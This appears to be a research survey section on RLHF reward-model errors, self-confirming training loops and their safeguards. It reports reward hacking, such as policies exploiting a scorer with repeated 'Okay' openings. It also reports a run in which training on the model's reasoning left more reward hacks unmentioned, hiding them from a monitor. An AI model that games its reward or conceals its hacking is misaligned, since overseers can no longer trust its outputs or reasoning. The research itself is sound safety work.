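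The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write short stories and replies as a counsellor. They measured quality with a separate benchmark for each task. "End" is the average over the last quarter of training.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

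With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. Nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic".

These patterns are a problem for any scorer that rates one response at a time. Opening a single reply with "Okay" is harmless, so a scorer that rates it good is right about that reply. The opening becomes a fault only when too many replies share it. Restoring dropped labels wouldn't fix this, because people judging single replies may have no reason to reject those that open with "Okay".

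Correcting the reward model didn't solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues trained it again on the original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 more aimed at the faults they had found. Its test accuracy was almost unchanged (78.6% against 78.5%), and the policy exploited the new model in mostly different ways.

Dynalize has also been used only for rewards. In masked training, its list of faults could define exceptions, so that the mask never drops a penalty from text that shows a listed fault. For faults like the "Okay" openings, training would also need the added penalties. Dynalize can't find a fault until the policy shows it.

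Dividing the reward among larger parts of a response may limit some of the scorer's errors. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing the reward too finely amplifies the reward model's local errors, so its method divides the reward among sentences first. This may help with scattered errors on single words, but not if the scorer misjudges a whole sentence, such as a flattering one.

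### Signals that reach other parts of the response

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training signal acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training signal, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant.

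Leaving the reasoning out of the score does not completely prevent the score from affecting it. In Baldo and colleagues' story-writing run, the reward model never scored the reasoning, but the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

### What to monitor during a run

The most direct warning sign is the share of text that the mask drops in each topic, style and language, with dropped rewards and dropped penalties counted separately. For the flattering sentence, the mask drops every penalty and no rewards. A single figure for all text could hide this imbalance, as in the earlier example of errors on Welsh text. One-sided dropping shows where people should check a sample, but it doesn't prove that the scorer is wrong, since a good mask also drops most penalties on true sentences in rejected answers.

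The gap between the scorer and an independent evaluator also matters, especially if it widens during the run. The two checkers in the Mask-DPO experiment gave very different estimates of the improvement. But the size of the gap predicts the harm poorly. In the runs with different software, Arunkumar and colleagues' sufficiency scorer always rated responses 0.14 to 0.31 too high, while the damage varied more than fivefold.

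An independent average score can also hide a fault. When the researchers tested the padding model on real access rules, it had the highest overall score of the models they compared. It named nearly every feature, so it rarely missed a relevant one, and this raised its score more than the irrelevant features lowered it. Researchers should therefore also track specific traits, such as flattery, padding and repeated openings. Soubki and colleagues recommend measuring these throughout training instead of only at the end. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

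To measure how much of a change the mask caused, researchers can copy the policy partway through the run, train the copy without the mask on some of the same prompts, and compare how often each version shows a trait. Detecting an increase from 10% to 15% takes about 700 responses from each version. The copy has to be separate because unmasked examples in the main run would update the same parameters as the masked ones. They would also do little to correct the policy. If 10% of the responses in the flattery example went unmasked, only seven of the 70 penalties would return, and the total would still be +23.

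## Repeating rounds when the policy influences its own scorer

The flattery example assumed a fixed scorer. In a self-confirming loop, the scorer changes with the policy because the ratings come from the policy's own votes, its confidence, or a later model trained on its output. Each round's ratings change the policy, which then writes the next batch of responses and influences their scores.

### When the policy votes on its own answers

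Suppose researchers ask a policy which field Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize was in, but have no answer key. The policy answers "medicine" in 60% of its samples, "chemistry" in 30% and "physics" in 10%. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to every sample with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. The "medicine" samples get 1 and the "chemistry" samples, which are correct, get 0, so 90% of the samples get the wrong reward.

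A softer rule rewards each answer by its frequency: 0.6 for "medicine", 0.3 for "chemistry" and 0.1 for "physics". The correct rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so the mean error is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.58. That is about a third lower, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group, and most of the improvement disappears. For ten samples in these proportions, the advantages are:

| Source of the reward | "Medicine" | "Chemistry" | "Physics" |
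|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −0.65 | +1.53 | −0.65 |
| Majority vote | +0.82 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| Frequency | +0.78 | −0.89 | −2.00 |

Both voting rules train the policy towards "medicine" almost equally strongly. A disagreement mask would not help if its scorer were the policy's own confidence. The vote labels "medicine" good and "chemistry" bad, and the policy is confident in the first and gives the second a low rating. Because the label and the scorer agree on every sample, the mask would drop nothing.

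### What repeated selection converges to

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed loops of this kind. In their model, an image generator offers a user $K$ versions of a picture, and the next generator trains only on the versions that users pick. The chance of picking version $x$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is the reward. If $K$ is large and each new generator reproduces its training data exactly, then

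$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ after $t$ rounds. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the others, "medicine" rises from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds, and "chemistry" falls from 30% to 2%. The samples agree more with every round, so researchers who tracked only agreement would see steady progress.

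For any $K$, the expected score rises by at least an amount that depends on how much the scores vary:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\text{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward that the original model's outputs can reach. The variance shrinks to zero over the rounds, and the model eventually produces only the original model's highest-scoring outputs. The proof holds for any fixed reward with an upper limit, so the process converges to these outputs whether or not their scores are accurate.

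Adding reliable data in every round can prevent this. If half of each round's training data were text with the answer "chemistry", that answer would win the vote after one round, and the loop would then reinforce it. If a third were, it would win after three rounds. A fixed scorer that always favours "medicine" is harder to overcome. With half of the data reliable, "medicine" settles at 21%, and it disappears only if at least 63% of the data is reliable. Coupling can therefore help once outside data has corrected the policy, because the scorer changes with the policy.

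Ferbach and colleagues prove the general versions. With enough real data and no selection, a model that starts close to the best fit returns to it. With selection, the model stays within a bounded distance of the real data, but its expected score remains above the starting level.

The selections can also be partly wrong. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) let some users choose by a different reward, as malicious users might. The true reward still rises if the two rewards are positively correlated over the model's outputs. If the correlation is negative, the rise is no longer guaranteed, even with real data added. The same algebra applies to a scorer that is right about most text but prefers the worse responses in the rest.

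### When several models train on each other's output

Selection can also backfire when models train on each other's output. Suppose people select a model's summaries for accuracy, and the accurate ones tend to be shorter. Selection directly raises the model's accuracy by 1 point. But a second model trains on the short summaries and learns to leave out details. The first model then trains on the second model's output, which lowers its accuracy by 1.5 points, so more selection makes it 0.5 points less accurate overall.

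Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, observed such a reversal with two small image generators. One generator's reward favoured warm colours and the other's favoured cool ones. Raising the share of selected images in the first generator's training data from 50% to 60% increased its reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other generator, but lowered its reward when more than 30% did.

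The researchers prove that two such models stabilize if each trains on enough real data, but this doesn't mean selection has improved them. In their experiment, two 0.5-billion-parameter language models trained only on each other's kind of text. The models' rewards on their own tasks hardly changed, and the experiment did not show a reversal.

### Measuring noise, coupling and skew

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, introduced three measures for loops without answer keys. For $G$ samples, let $r_i$ be the reward used in training, $r_i^*$ the correct reward, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the policy's own samples would give. Noise and coupling are

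$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - r_i^*|, \qquad \text{coupling} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

In the "medicine" case, majority voting has a noise of 0.9 and frequency rewards have 0.58. Both have a coupling of 1 because the policy is the only source of the reward.

The third measure, skew, shows whether the errors mostly give too much reward or too little. It is the total under-reward divided by the total over-reward, minus $p/(1-p)$, the ratio expected at accuracy $p$ if errors were equally likely on right and wrong answers. A negative skew means too much reward.

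Skew can mislead on a single question, so researchers should pool many questions before calculating it. For "medicine", the under-reward is 0.3 and the over-reward 0.6, a ratio of 0.5. The expected ratio is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the skew is +0.07, which suggests slightly too little reward. With majority voting, the skew on a single question can never be negative, but it can be over several. If the policy gets a second question right 90% of the time, the vote makes no errors on that question. Accuracy over both questions is then 60%, so the expected ratio is 1.5. The actual ratio is still 0.5, which gives a skew of −1.

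### Why rewarding wrong answers does the most harm

To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic problems with known answers. They deliberately introduced errors into the correct rewards. Flipping more rewards slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually made training collapse. For the same amount of noise, final accuracy was lower when more of the errors rewarded wrong answers.

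Stronger coupling improved training on questions where the majority was right and reinforced the error where it was wrong. At the same noise level, errors that followed the policy's own predictions did more harm than errors unrelated to them.

In a second experiment, the researchers used ordinary majority voting and corrected only some of its errors.

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
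| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of rewards for wrong answers | 66.6% |
| 30% of rewards for wrong answers | 75.4% |
| 50% of rewards for wrong answers | 83.1% |
| All rewards for wrong answers | 96.0% |
| All missing rewards for right answers | 74.8% |

Part of the difference comes from the number of errors. When the majority answer is wrong, it is at least as common as the right one, so there are at least as many undeserved rewards as missing ones. But the experiment with constant noise also showed a difference in the same direction, and optimistic scorers did more damage in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment.

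The 96.0% result is especially relevant to masking. If "medicine" loses its undeserved reward and "chemistry" still gets none, all ten samples have a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. Correcting every reward for a wrong answer therefore has the same effect as dropping every question where the vote is wrong. The model could do without those questions because enough correctly labelled ones remained. Correcting only the missing rewards gives both "medicine" and "chemistry" a reward of 1, so training discourages only "physics".

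### Several policies that score each other

Tan and colleagues' remedy, RLER, trains several copies of the policy and pools their answers. Each copy trains on different questions, but learns from samples that all the copies wrote. The reward for an answer combines its share of the pooled samples with the result of the pooled vote:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,(\text{share of pooled samples}) + \alpha\,(1 \text{ if it wins the vote, otherwise } 0)$$

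The weight $\alpha$ is the ensemble's confidence in the winning answer, based on the vote and the token probabilities. RLER also drops some winning samples when $\alpha$ is low. After training, it merges the copies into one model.

Suppose a second copy answers "medicine" in 20% of samples, "chemistry" in 70% and "physics" in 10%. The pooled shares are 40%, 50% and 10%. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, "chemistry" gets 0.75 and "medicine" 0.20, so training now favours the right answer. If the second copy instead answers "medicine" in 60% of samples, as the first does, $\alpha$ is 0.6. "Medicine" then gets 0.84 and "chemistry" 0.12, so the ensemble doesn't correct the error.

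The table compares RLER with other training methods. The mathematics columns are for a 7-billion-parameter model, with two copies for RLER. The arithmetic columns are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with four copies.

| Training | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, solved in 8 attempts | Arithmetic, average accuracy | Arithmetic, solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% | 41.5% | 89.2% |
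| Majority voting | 33.0% | 47.1% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Best other method without answers | 35.3% | 51.2% | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |

RLER comes within 1.4 points of training on correct answers in mathematics, but is still almost 22 points behind in arithmetic. Every method that trained without correct answers also reduced the share of problems the model could solve in several attempts, which fits the prediction that repeated selection removes variety. Before training, the arithmetic model could find the right answer to most problems given enough attempts, but voting then trained it away from many of those answers.

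Pooling the votes accounted for about 10 of the 14 points that RLER gained over majority voting in arithmetic. But the copies all start from the same model, which limits their independence. In the mathematics run, the pooled vote beat the average copy by 0.5 points at the start of training, 4.9 points 40% of the way through, and only 2.1 points at the end. An ensemble built from different original models might do better, though models from different developers also share many errors.

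### Masking the answer when the vote supplies the label

Majority voting can fail even more completely. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, models trained with majority voting improved at first, then began giving the same final answer to every question in a batch. A model that always gives the same answer wins every vote. The final-answer tokens diverged from the reference model much more than the reasoning did.

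When the method masks the final answer, the vote rewards only the reasoning. Training then remained stable for ten epochs, and removing the mask brought the collapse back. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of their normal update was about as stable as masking them completely, but accuracy declined gradually at half the normal update and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

Averaged over nine benchmarks, the full method scored 43.3% on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.4% for majority voting at its best point before the collapse and 43.9% for training on correct answers. Removing the mask lowered the averages for the three models tested by only 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the mask's main benefit is stability.

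This mask blocks one way the vote reinforces itself, but it doesn't correct the vote. Reasoning that leads to "medicine" still gets a reward, and the mask covers the word only in the marked final answer, not where it appears earlier in the reasoning. Taking more samples doesn't solve this either. One model's average stayed at 34.4% when the number of samples rose from 8 to 64. In the "medicine" case, more samples would only make the wrong answer win more reliably.

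### When repeated training leaves a trait unchanged

The selection formula also implies that a loop should have no effect when the model offers only one version ($K = 1$). There is nothing to select, so the expected score doesn't rise and the next model copies the last one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They trained models to show one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or hostility towards people, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output.

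When every round restarted from the original model and used plain imitation, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials strengthened a trait by at least 15 points out of 100. Whether a trait grew also depended on small details. In one experiment on optimism with chat responses, the trait grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples, but almost vanished when it was trained on 26. None of ten repetitions with new random seeds reproduced the increase. Where traits did grow, the text often became incoherent, in one case turning into strings of emoji.

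DPO on a continually updated model was the exception. In each round, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Traits grew in many settings, sometimes to the maximum, while the text often stayed coherent. This setup effectively assumes a judge who always prefers the trait, so it shows the effect of steady selection but not how often such selection occurs. The drift penalty was also measured from the previous round's model, so each round allowed the policy to move further from the original.

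Restarting from the original model before each round mostly prevented the growth. One trait still grew in one configuration, but it stopped growing after the second round. The experiments were small, with 12 test questions per trait and another language model as the grader. Still, they suggest that reusing a model's output is less dangerous than repeatedly selecting from it and updating the same model. The results are also consistent with the slight loss of knowledge seen with Token Cleaning's updated scorer, which did not look like a self-confirming loop.

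### Gains that exist only in the loop's own scores

A loop can also appear to improve because it keeps versions that scored well by chance. Suppose four versions of a system all have a true accuracy of 50%. On 16 test questions, each score has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the four scores about 63% on average. With 256 questions, the best scores about 53% on average.

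Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in loops that rewrote a model's instructions but not its parameters. In each round the model proposed four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions, which stayed the same every round. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

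On one task with 16 questions, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6. Most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't lead to better final results than keeping the highest-scoring version.

Testing the first and current versions on 64 questions that the loop never used removed the average overstatement. It also reduced the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to detect a gain of a few points. Researchers using masked training risk a similar overstatement if they use the same validation set to choose a new threshold or scorer after each round.

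### A loop that learned from an inverted label

Distrusting the policy's judgement can be a mistake, because the outside label is sometimes wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that reviewed contracts and had another model rewrite its instructions to raise its score. The software that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing. One contract marked this way lacked legally required tax clauses. The system correctly reported the problem, but the grader counted this as an error, and the rewriting model then deleted the tax rules from the instructions.

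A disagreement filter could have helped here, because the system was right and the label was wrong. Held-out cases might not have revealed the mistake, because if their labels had come from the same software, deleting the tax rules could have raised the held-out score too. Wahi's held-out sets were also small. The largest had 19 cases, but others had only four to eight, and in those a single case changed the score by 12 to 25 points.

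### Choosing safeguards

These safeguards address different parts of the loop. The table applies each one to the policy that prefers "medicine".

| Safeguard | Effect on the error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scorers | Can outvote it | They may share the error |
| Fresh outside labels | Penalise it directly | The vote can outweigh them, and some may be wrong |
| Restarting from the original model | Limits how far it grows over the rounds | The original model may already make it |
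| Held-out audit | Reveals it | Does not correct it, and can miss rare errors |
| Masking the final answer | Stops direct reinforcement of the answer | Rewards the reasoning behind it |

Restarting is probably less effective if the model trains long enough in each round to reproduce its data closely, because it then learns whatever the data contain, wherever it started. In that case, researchers also need to replace some of the data.

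Outside labels work best when majority voting isn't used to score the unlabeled questions. In a group of ten samples, majority voting gives "medicine" a total advantage of +4.90, and a correct label gives it −3.93. If voting scores the unlabeled questions, researchers need correct labels for more than 55% of such questions before the average total advantage for "medicine" turns negative. With labels for 10%, the average is still +4.02. If they drop the unlabeled questions instead, the same 10% gives −0.39, which is weak but in the right direction.

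If the scorer shares the policy's belief, the mask must also exempt those outside labels, or it will drop them as disagreements.
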